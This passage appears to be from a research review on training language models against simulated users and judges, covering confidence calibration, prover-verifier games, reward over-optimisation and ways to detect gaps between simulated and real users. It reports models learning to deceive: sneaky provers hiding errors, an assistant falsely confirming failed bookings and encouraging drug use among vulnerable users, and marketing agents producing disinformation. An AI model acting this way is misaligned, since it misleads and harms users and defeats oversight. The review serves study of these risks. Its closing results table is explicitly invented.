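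The factual model's large error follows almost automatically from the instructions, which told people to take each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. A paragraph that expresses no doubt then leaves them 100 per cent confident, so the calibration error is the share of answers that are wrong. People are less trusting without such instructions. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overestimated a model's accuracy but did not assume that every unhedged answer was right.

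Comparing the last two rows is a fairer test of the surrogate reader, because both models express confidence. Training with the surrogate cut people's calibration error from 0.163 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.135 to 0.192) to 0.116 (0.091 to 0.145), though the intervals overlap slightly. Most of the improvement over the factual model therefore came from the summaries, and there is only modest direct evidence that the reader-based reward helped people.

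The crowdworkers were also an unusual group. Of 117 people who tried a first qualifying task, 32 gave the expected answers, and the best 15 went on to the main task. Band and colleagues later removed five more people and all their responses because their agreement with Claude, the simulated reader, had fallen sharply. Some of those five may have stopped paying attention, but removing people who disagree with Claude makes the remaining responses a weaker test of whether it interprets text as people do.

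Even after this selection, Claude matched people's individual judgements less well than their averages. When people and Claude read the same paragraph from the fully trained model, their confidence correlated at 0.63. Two people's confidence correlated at 0.89, although that figure comes from only about 5 per cent of the sample. People and Claude can have a similar overall calibration error even if they disagree about many individual paragraphs.

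Band and colleagues note that many of the policy's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, and this is the experiment's biggest limitation. Reading "a 75% chance" as 75 per cent takes little interpretation, so the experiment could hardly have exposed a disagreement about what "likely" means. It shows that people can use calibrated percentages in running text, but leaves open whether a simulated listener can teach a model to use ordinary hedges.

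The method also worked on other kinds of question and on short biographies, at least with simulated readers. For biographies, Claude checked each claim and its stated confidence separately. Calibration error fell from 0.60 for the factual model to 0.27 for the fully trained one, and the share of correct claims rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Part of that rise probably came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In one biography, the model hedged most of the facts about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne but expressed certainty that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1. The evaluation filtered out subjective claims before scoring, so the model was not penalised for certainty about them.

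### How a policy inherits the listener's errors

A policy trained against a simulated listener learns how that listener interprets each phrase, including any misreadings. Suppose the listener reads "likely" as a 90 per cent chance and people read it as 70 per cent. Training with a proper scoring rule leads the policy to write "likely" when it is 90 per cent sure, because that gives the listener the right forecast. If the policy does this perfectly, 90 of every 100 answers marked "likely" are right. The simulated listener's calibration error is then zero, but people underestimate the accuracy of the same answers by 20 percentage points.

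That gap can change what people do. If they check every answer they think is less than 80 per cent likely to be right, they will check all 100 of these answers, when they would have checked none had they understood the policy's confidence correctly.

More training would not fix the error, because the reward depends on how the simulated listener interprets each phrase. Suppose another phrase, "very probably", means 90 per cent to people but only 70 per cent to the simulated listener. When the policy is 90 per cent sure, "likely" earns an average reward of −0.33 and "very probably" earns −0.44. Switching to the phrase that people would understand correctly lowers the reward, and would also score worse in a test with the same listener.

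A simulated listener that reads a phrase too low can make real readers overconfident, which is usually more dangerous than making them underconfident. For the biography test, Band and colleagues gave Claude a table of probability words from an older human study, in which "possible" means 30 per cent. The pooled human data in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* put it at 46 per cent. A policy trained against a listener using this table would write "possible" for claims with a 30 per cent chance, and people who read the word as 46 per cent would be 16 points too confident. Band and colleagues used the table only for evaluation, so their policy didn't learn this particular error.

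An error inherited from the simulated listener does less harm if that listener still ranks phrases in the same order as people do. People can then tell that an "almost certain" answer is more likely to be right than a "likely" one, even if they misjudge how reliable each is. Over time they might also notice that "likely" answers from this system are nearly always right, and adjust.

LACIE is sensitive to a different kind of error. It uses only the listener's decision to accept or reject an answer, so misreading a phrase matters if it changes that decision. In the trivia game about relying on an AI agent, people relied on moderate phrases such as "I believe it's" roughly half the time. If a simulated listener always rejected such phrases, LACIE would rank a moderately worded wrong answer as highly as a confident right one, even though about half of real readers might act on the wrong answer.

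For a short list of phrases, developers can measure how people interpret them instead of having a language model guess. Belem and colleagues did this for 14 expressions of uncertainty with only 94 participants. A developer could build similar data into the simulated listener. This would remove the average error in the example, but the listener still wouldn't capture how interpretations vary by person and topic, and it would need another way to judge detail and tone.

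### Scoring the number and leaving out the listener

A developer can also avoid inherited errors by having the model state its confidence as a number and scoring that number against the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for models that reason at length before answering. Their method, RLCR, gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* uses the same reward.

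Damani and colleagues proved that this reward doesn't encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers with low confidence, as some calibration rewards do. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *q* honestly, the average reward is *q*². An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right therefore gets 0.49 on average, and one with a 40 per cent chance gets 0.16, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

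The same guarantee fails if a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one. An honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would then score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. By this calculation, the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Band and colleagues could use a logarithm safely because they scored the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A paragraph that dismissed a wrong answer without raising the probability of the right one would score poorly.

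Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared a model trained with their reward to one trained with an ordinary reward for correctness alone, and also tested both on six sets of other kinds of questions.

| Questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
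| Training task, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Training task, with confidence scored | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other questions, with confidence scored | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's stated confidence also began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which it hadn't done at all before. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers, so the total exceeded 100 per cent.

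None of the main experiments involved human readers. People interpret numbers more consistently than words, and Fregosi and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved people's decisions on logic puzzles. But a model trained this way would get the same reward for three assured paragraphs ending in "confidence: 0.4" as for three hesitant paragraphs ending the same way. People's confidence in an AI's answer rises with its length and detail, so some readers would probably trust the prose over the number. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a listener judge the whole response to capture such cues.

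A developer could combine the two approaches by first training the model to state an accurate number, then using a listener, ideally one fitted to human data, only to check that the surrounding text leaves readers with about the same confidence. An error in the listener would then distort the wording but not the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and readers could still use the number to correct a misleading phrase.

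### A simulated checker of reasoning

Simulated judges can also help people check an argument step by step. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote worked solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

Training alternated between the verifier and the prover over several rounds. The researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, set by its prompt. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it scored highly. The prover's solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round, which exposed the verifier to new kinds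 of convincing errors. By contrast, the simulated listeners in LACIE and in the work of Band and colleagues stayed fixed while the policy changed.

By the later rounds, the sneaky solutions were quite subtle. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet of wall, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

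In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When training included the verifier, people's accuracy on the helpful solutions rose from round to round.

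By the end, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those the prover had written before any of this training, so the method had made solutions neither easier nor harder to check. The prover solved considerably more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the version trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The verifier wasn't designed to imitate a person. Training against it likely helped human readers because a small model and a hurried person have similar limits. Both have trouble following a solution that jumps about, but can follow one that sets out each step. Consistent with this explanation, the verifier's size mattered. One with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to strong performance but poor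 legibility. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have improved results at these two extremes. Still, the results suggest that a more capable judge isn't necessarily a better stand-in for people.

The verifier's weaknesses also seemed to match people's. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions over successive training rounds. The researchers consider this pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Practice should have made the contractors better, but fatigue could explain the decline.

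The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. The verifier still learned from solutions marked right or wrong. People's accuracy in judging this prover's solutions did not change significantly from round to round. The pilot's flaws make this only weak evidence that rewarding a policy for a simulated judge's approval alone doesn't help people. But in LACIE, linguistic calibration and the successful prover-verifier training, the policy's reward also depended on the correct answer, so none of their human tests shows a benefit from approval alone.

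## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a simulated user?

When a model is trained for long enough against a simulated user, its scores from that user usually keep rising, but the benefit to real people can level off or turn into harm. Tying the reward to a correct answer reduces this risk, but some requests, such as help with a personal statement, have no correct answer. For those, the reward has to come from a simulated user or an LLM grader, and training will push the model towards whatever that judge mistakenly rewards.

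An answer can get a top score because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. A simulator can therefore pass every check on ordinary answers and still fail when a model is optimised hard against it.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a developer keeps the one that a simulator scores highest. The answers' value to people is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's score is that value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. This simulator is excellent on ordinary answers, where its scores have a 0.89 correlation with human value and its average error is zero.

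The variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of human value (1) and error (0.25), so their standard deviation is √1.25, or 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has an expected score of 1.97. Human value accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the scores, and therefore for 1.58 of that expected score. The other 0.39 is error. A developer who trusted the score would overestimate the improvement by a quarter.

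Selection still helps in this example. A perfect simulator would have chosen an answer worth 1.77 on average, so the imperfect one achieves almost 90 per cent of the possible benefit. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers raises the expected score to 3.62 and the expected real value to 2.90. With errors of this kind, harder optimisation widens the gap between the score and the real value, but it also improves the answers.

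### When harder optimisation does harm

The answers' real value to people can fall if the simulator has a systematic error that optimisation can exploit. For example, one answer in 1,000 might flatter the user. That answer is worth −1 to people, but the simulator always scores it 10, so it outscores the other answers whenever it appears.

| Answers to choose from | Real value without the blind spot | Chance that at least one answer flatters | Real value with the blind spot |
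|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.58 | 2% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 10% | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 63% | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

The simulator's score rises throughout the table, while the real value rises and then collapses. A check on 200 ordinary answers would find no flattering answers 82 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach the collapse much sooner than random sampling, because each high reward for a flattering answer makes the model more likely to give another.

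*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found this rise and fall in real language models. A "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people and labelled the data used to train other reward models. As a policy was optimised against one of these imperfect copies, its gold-standard score first rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when the copy was used to pick the best of many answers. Larger policies were about as prone to it as smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

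Both studies use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved the policy from the starting model. This is the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over the trained policy's responses, where *P* is the probability of a response under the trained policy and *Q* is its probability under the starting model. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 1.84. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the real reward roughly follows *d*(α − β log *d*), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The real reward peaks when log *d* equals α/β − 1, and training beyond that point lowers it.

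Random errors in the reward can also make optimisation fail if extreme errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model and no more useful. If the errors are instead light-tailed, like those of a normal distribution, and independent of quality, real value can keep rising as the policy is allowed to diverge further from the starting model.

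For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. A policy that produced such answers 1% of the time would gain about 20 points on average, at a divergence of only 0.08. It could gain the same 20 points at a divergence of 0.01 by using errors above 10,000 instead. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 200.

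Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. Many simulated judges also return a rating from 0 to 10 or a probability, which limits the size of any single error. But the reassuring half of the proof assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and the researchers doubt this holds in practice. A systematic blind spot is therefore a more realistic danger for simulated users than a few wildly inflated scores.

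### An experiment that changed only the simulator

The best evidence on how the choice of simulator affects real users comes from Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same algorithm, graders and scoring instructions, and changed only the simulated user. A typical run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

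The four main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic one role-played a user from a prompt and wrote its own opening message. The second took its opening message from a real WildChat user and role-played the rest. The third did the same but also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also started from real opening messages, but the researchers had fine-tuned its model on what people typed in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

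The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from that reply. The table also shows results from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Three other language models checked each assistant's reply against a list of requirements.

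| Simulator used in training | Score with the basic simulator | Score with an unseen fine-tuned simulator | Wins over starting assistant, WildBench | Wins over starting assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play, real opening and personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% | not tested |
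| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the result no better than the starting assistant. It won 50.6 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent with the role-play-trained one. The basic simulator's scores for all four trained assistants were within about a point of each other, so they did not reflect these differences in people's preferences.

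The graders may explain part of the failure. LLM graders supplied the reward in every run, and the same two graders produced the scores in the table. On their scores, the role-play-trained assistant also improved by 12 points with a simulator it had not encountered before, but people saw no such improvement. The assistant may therefore have partly learned to use wording that these graders score highly, although the human test covered only writing tasks and the simulated one covered all kinds. Because the simulators never supplied the ratings, the experiment shows the effect of how simulated users talk, but doesn't test rewards based on their satisfaction.

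It is also unclear how much of the human result came from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages, while the basic one invented its own. On WildBench, real openings alone produced a significant gain. The fairest comparison would have been with the assistants trained using real openings and role-play, but people never tried them. On WildBench, however, the fine-tuned simulator beat that alternative with a win rate of 60 per cent.

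Personas added little. On WildBench, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0 per cent of comparisons (±2.8 points) with the one trained on real openings alone. Using newer and larger role-playing models, up to 32 billion parameters, brought no significant gain either. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger did help. Assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions beat the starting assistant 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of the time. Greater size probably helps a model imitate real users only when it has their messages to learn from, and otherwise just makes its writing more fluent. Language models judged all of these comparisons, so the results don't establish that people would notice the differences.

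The human result has a narrow scope. The writing tasks in the human study were a favourable test, because on WildBench the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and was not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Participants said which reply they preferred but not which claims they believed, so an assistant could win these comparisons and still mislead people about how sure it is.

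### Overfitting to one simulated user

Errors in a simulated conversation build up, because each unrealistic reply changes the rest of the conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on how far this can shift the total reward. Let δ be the total difference between the probabilities that the simulator and a real user give to each possible next reply. If δ is the same at every turn and each turn can earn at most one point, the total rewards with simulated and real users differ by at most δ × *H*(*H* + 1)/2 over *H* turns. With a δ of 0.02, the limit is 0.3 points over five turns, or 6 per cent of the maximum reward. Over 20 turns it is 4.2 points, or 21 per cent.

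This is a worst case, but δ also depends on the policy. It measures the simulator's error in the conversations the policy produces, and training can steer these towards situations the simulator handles badly. Suh and colleagues saw a similar build-up. When they tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator fell further behind as conversations grew longer. When they tested with a role-playing simulator instead, the gap hardly changed.

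Basing the reward on checkable facts doesn't prevent this problem. In *LOGIGEN*, agents handled customer requests and were rewarded for the final state of a database. The simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, affected only what the agents heard during the conversation and did not score them. *LOGIGEN* trained one agent with the simulator's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) set to 0.1, and another with it set to 1.0.

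The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. In the shopping tasks, the first agent's success rate with GPT-4.1 as the customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, but it did not fall with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with both models, and eventually did better than the first agent with GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints from one particular model.

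The contrast between the two test customers makes overfitting a convincing explanation. The main training runs in *LOGIGEN* applied no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made overfitting easier. However, GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment shows a failure to transfer between simulators but doesn't measure any loss with people.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a user simulator to train agents to cope with unfamiliar users. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including some in which users had reported why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for 13 kinds of behaviour found in that data, such as withholding a requirement, changing the goal midway or not answering a clarifying question. They then froze the simulator and trained agents with it.

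Across eight test environments and nine simulators that neither agent had encountered in training, the agent trained with MIMESIS as the user averaged 29.5, while an agent trained the same way with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The MIMESIS agent scored higher with every simulator, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had ranked MIMESIS last of six simulators at reproducing real work sessions, so a simulator that does poorly on one test of realism can evidently still be useful for training.

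Phan and colleagues tested the agents only with simulated users, so it is unknown whether people would benefit. Testing with nine simulators gives better evidence than testing with one, but five of the nine were general-purpose models that may share habits, such as being too cooperative. In the Berkeley experiment, an assistant improved by 12 points with an unseen simulator but did not improve with people.

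### Learning to manipulate the user

A policy can also raise its reward by changing what the user believes or wants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B over repeated rounds of conversations with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another copy of the model played most of the users.

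In one setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they gave poor ratings when the assistant reported the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

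The false booking confirmation is a confident wrong answer that the user accepts. Real people would probably accept it at first too, since they couldn't see the error. A more realistic simulated user would therefore not fix the problem. The rating would have to come later, after the user had reached the airport and learned that the confirmation was false.

Many real users would object to a chatbot encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that it also learned to do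 this when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible, so some other difference between the groups was enough to tell them apart.

An average rating would hardly reveal such behaviour. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2 per cent from 20 to 100 per cent, approval among all users would rise by only 1.6 points. Training still responds to this difference because it rewards each conversation separately. As long as the policy can tell the two groups apart, it can exploit the vulnerable users without losing approval from the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

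The attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less able to detect.

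Williams and colleagues designed some simulated users to be exploitable and included no real users. The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to target exploitable users even when they are a small minority, and their results with 2 per cent of such users support this. A simulator that leaves out credulous people, as many seem to, would not teach a policy to target them, but it also would not show developers how the policy treats them.

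Deception can also emerge when the reward comes from an audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent, while vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Because the audience was simulated, the results don't show whether such claims would win over real customers or voters, but the trained models produced false claims either way.

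### Which remedies help during training?

Basing the simulator on human data is the best-supported remedy here, because it is the only one that led to a measured improvement with people. But the fine-tuned simulator in the Berkeley experiment learned from conversations with older ChatGPT models, and a policy in training may produce replies unlike any in those logs. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but it also makes it harder for the policy to learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question early.

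Another option is to update the simulator as the policy changes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) provides some support for this, although the model being trained was a simulator, not an assistant. The researchers rewarded the simulator when a second model, the discriminator, classified its conversations as real. When they trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to fool it, and the simulator's conversations became easier to distinguish from real ones. Retraining the discriminator as the simulator changed prevented this. Kirchner and colleagues likewise retrained their verifier after each round. Updating a simulated user, however, requires new data from people talking to the latest policy, and simulation was meant to reduce the need for such data.

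Varying the simulated user has helped in some experiments but not in others. More random wording prevented the overfitting in *LOGIGEN*, while personas added almost nothing in the Berkeley experiment. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted some of the simulated customers' sentences before the agent read them. They trained agents on complete messages, messages with deletions, a mixture of both, or messages with deletions that became more frequent over time.

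| Training, 4-billion-parameter agent | τ²-bench, complete messages | τ²-bench, 40% deleted | ToolWOZ, complete messages | ToolWOZ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% of sentences deleted | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete messages did not make agents better at handling them. Mixtures and gradual schedules gave no gain beyond noise either, and three runs of the same configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. A different way of assigning credit did help. The agent wrote down what it still needed to know, and the algorithm compared its actions with those taken in similar situations in other conversations. This raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success with incomplete messages from 72.0 to 76.8 per cent on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

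These results are compatible. Random wording makes it harder for the agent to memorise one model's habits, while deleting sentences removes information the agent needs and leaves the rest of the customer's behaviour unchanged. Variety is most likely to help if it reflects how people differ. For training a system to express confidence, that would mean simulated listeners who interpret "likely" differently from one another, which random wording does not guarantee.

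Limiting how far the policy drifts from the starting model can stop training before the real reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how to set this limit for a given amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against those. The real gain grew roughly with the square root of either the divergence from the starting model or log *M*, whichever was smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons in the data. Once the divergence exceeds about log *M*, further drift brings no benefit and risks harm. By this formula, increasing the data from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 9 per cent.

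The formula offers little help with a simulator that only follows a prompt, because that simulator wasn't trained on a set of human comparisons. A developer would have to find the limit by testing checkpoints on people. Limiting drift also can't make a bad simulator useful. Suh and colleagues applied a small penalty for drift in every run, and the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator still did no better with people.

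A general limit on drift also does little to protect expressions of doubt, because a model can drop them with very little drift. If the starting model hedges a quarter of its answers, the trained model could stop hedging altogether at a divergence of log(1/0.75), or 0.29. That is less than a sixth of the divergence from choosing the best of 16 answers, so any limit loose enough to allow that selection would also allow a model that never expresses doubt.

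Pessimism means giving an answer a low score when the judge's estimate is unreliable. One way is to take the lowest score from several judges. Suppose three judges score an honest answer 6, 6 and 7, and a flattering answer 9, 9 and 3. The flattering answer has the higher average (7 against 6.3) but the lower minimum (3 against 6). Averaging two graders, as Suh and colleagues did, offers less protection because an inflated score from one can outweigh a low score from the other. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which pessimism and groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation.

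Pessimism also penalises good answers that are merely unfamiliar, such as a new and clearer way of expressing doubt, and it works only where the judges disagree. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When all five do so for the same answer, the lowest of their scores also favours the version without the hedge.

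## How can a gap between simulated and real judges be detected?

Only a test on people can measure the transfer gap, but a developer can find many faults in a simulated judge before recruiting anyone. The developer first decides what the judge must get right, then sets standards for its errors, runs automatic checks, and finally shows people the answers that the policy gives at several points in training.

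### What has to match

How training uses a simulated judge determines which of its errors matter.

| Use of the judge | What must match people | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which phrasings to test on people | Ranking | Rank correlation |
| Finding out how much a hedge lowers acceptance | Effect size | Error in the difference between two phrasings |
| Counting an answer as accepted or rejected | Level | Error in the acceptance rate |
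| Protecting the most credulous readers | Distribution | Wasserstein distance |

A simulated judge can rank items well but estimate their actual values badly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5 answered test questions in place of students. Its answers ranked the questions by difficulty in nearly the same order as the students' answers (rank correlation 0.87). But the typical error in the difficulty estimates was 1.90, on a scale where the questions ranged from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, rating every question as average would give a typical error of about 1.15. A test designer could use GPT-3.5's estimates to put the questions in order, but not to set a pass mark.

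The safest approach is to choose the measure and the passing score before seeing any results, because almost every simulator does well on some measure. In Wang and Hu's rerun of the trivia game, Qwen 72B ranked the human reliance rates well and Qwen 0.5B had the smallest error on the differences between subjects, but neither was fit to replace people.

### Yardsticks for an error

An error of 8 points is hard to interpret without comparing it with the error from a trivial rule and with the difference between two samples of people. Wang and Hu made both comparisons for the differences between subjects, and their best model failed both tests.

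A repeat human sample can also show when a gap between a simulator and people could largely reflect ordinary variation between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people act out the same customer service tasks. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates at each level of difficulty differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, but the groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. Ordinary variation does not explain the gap in communication style, where GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people and the human groups scored 87.4 against each other.

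A developer with only one human sample can split it at random and compare the halves. Smaller samples are noisier, so the halves will differ by about 40 per cent more than two samples of the original size would.

A good baseline for a simulated listener is a simple rule that counts an answer as rejected if it contains any hedging phrase from a list. If a language model predicts people's decisions no better than this rule does, it isn't contributing any understanding of tone.

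### Checks that need no people

The simplest check is to ask the judge the same question twice. Wang and Hu found that swapping the two answer options changed some reliance rates by more than 20 points. Even identical prompts gave different probabilities when the software processed them in batches of a different size. For Qwen 7B, this moved the average rates by only 0.36 points but the probability for one prompt by 21.5 points. This noise nearly disappears in an average over many questions, but it fully affects the rewards in a training method that scores each answer separately.

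A developer can test whether a result depends on details that should not matter by rewording the judge's instructions or adding a greeting to the answer. The developer should recheck every measure after each change, because a new prompt can improve one measure and worsen another, as personas did in Wang and Hu's study.

Testing a policy with a different simulator can reveal that it has learned patterns specific to the one it was trained with. Phan and colleagues argue that developers should judge a user simulator by how well policies trained with it perform with other simulators, as well as by its resemblance to people. If a policy's gain disappears with a new simulator, that is a clear warning that the gain may not carry over to people. Passing this test is weaker evidence that it will, since the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing simulator improved with an unfamiliar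 simulator but not with people.

Masking the answer shows whether a simulated listener is using knowledge that the people it stands in for lack. Suppose it accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, although the wording around them is the same. Readers who don't know the subject could not do that. If the difference disappears when software hides the answers, the listener was relying on subject knowledge. Hiding the confidence marker and keeping the answer tests for the opposite fault, because a listener whose verdicts then stay the same was not using the marker. A matched crossover, like the one Wang and Hu used for the agent's specialty, can test other cues in the same way.

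With an answer key, developers can run a further check before training starts. *CriticHack* (2026) proposes it for robots that learn from a model's scores of their videos. The developer runs the untrained robot through one round of attempts, scores them all and labels those in which it handled the wrong object. If these score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common, because even a little optimisation favours whatever scores above average. For expressions of confidence, the developer can sample several answers to each question and check whether confident wrong answers score higher than hesitant wrong ones. Most of the public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would clearly fail this check.

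The developer can continue this check during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the 25,600 answers a small policy gave in a training run and compared the judge's estimated probability that each answer was right with whether it was. The calibration error was 0.074 for a new kind of judge and 0.141 for a more conventional one. The new judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. Such a log can show whether a judge rewards wrong answers, but not whether people believe them.

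### Testing checkpoints on people

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training. Testing several checkpoints shows when the benefit to people stops, which a single test at the end cannot. Participants should see each checkpoint's own answers to the same questions, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Researchers should count refusals separately, because a policy can reduce false accepts by answering less often.

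The table shows invented results for a policy trained against a simulated listener.

| Checkpoint | Wrong answers the listener accepts | Wrong answers people accept | Right answers people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38% | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 28% | 32% | 79% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 76% |
| 3 | 12% | 33% | 70% |

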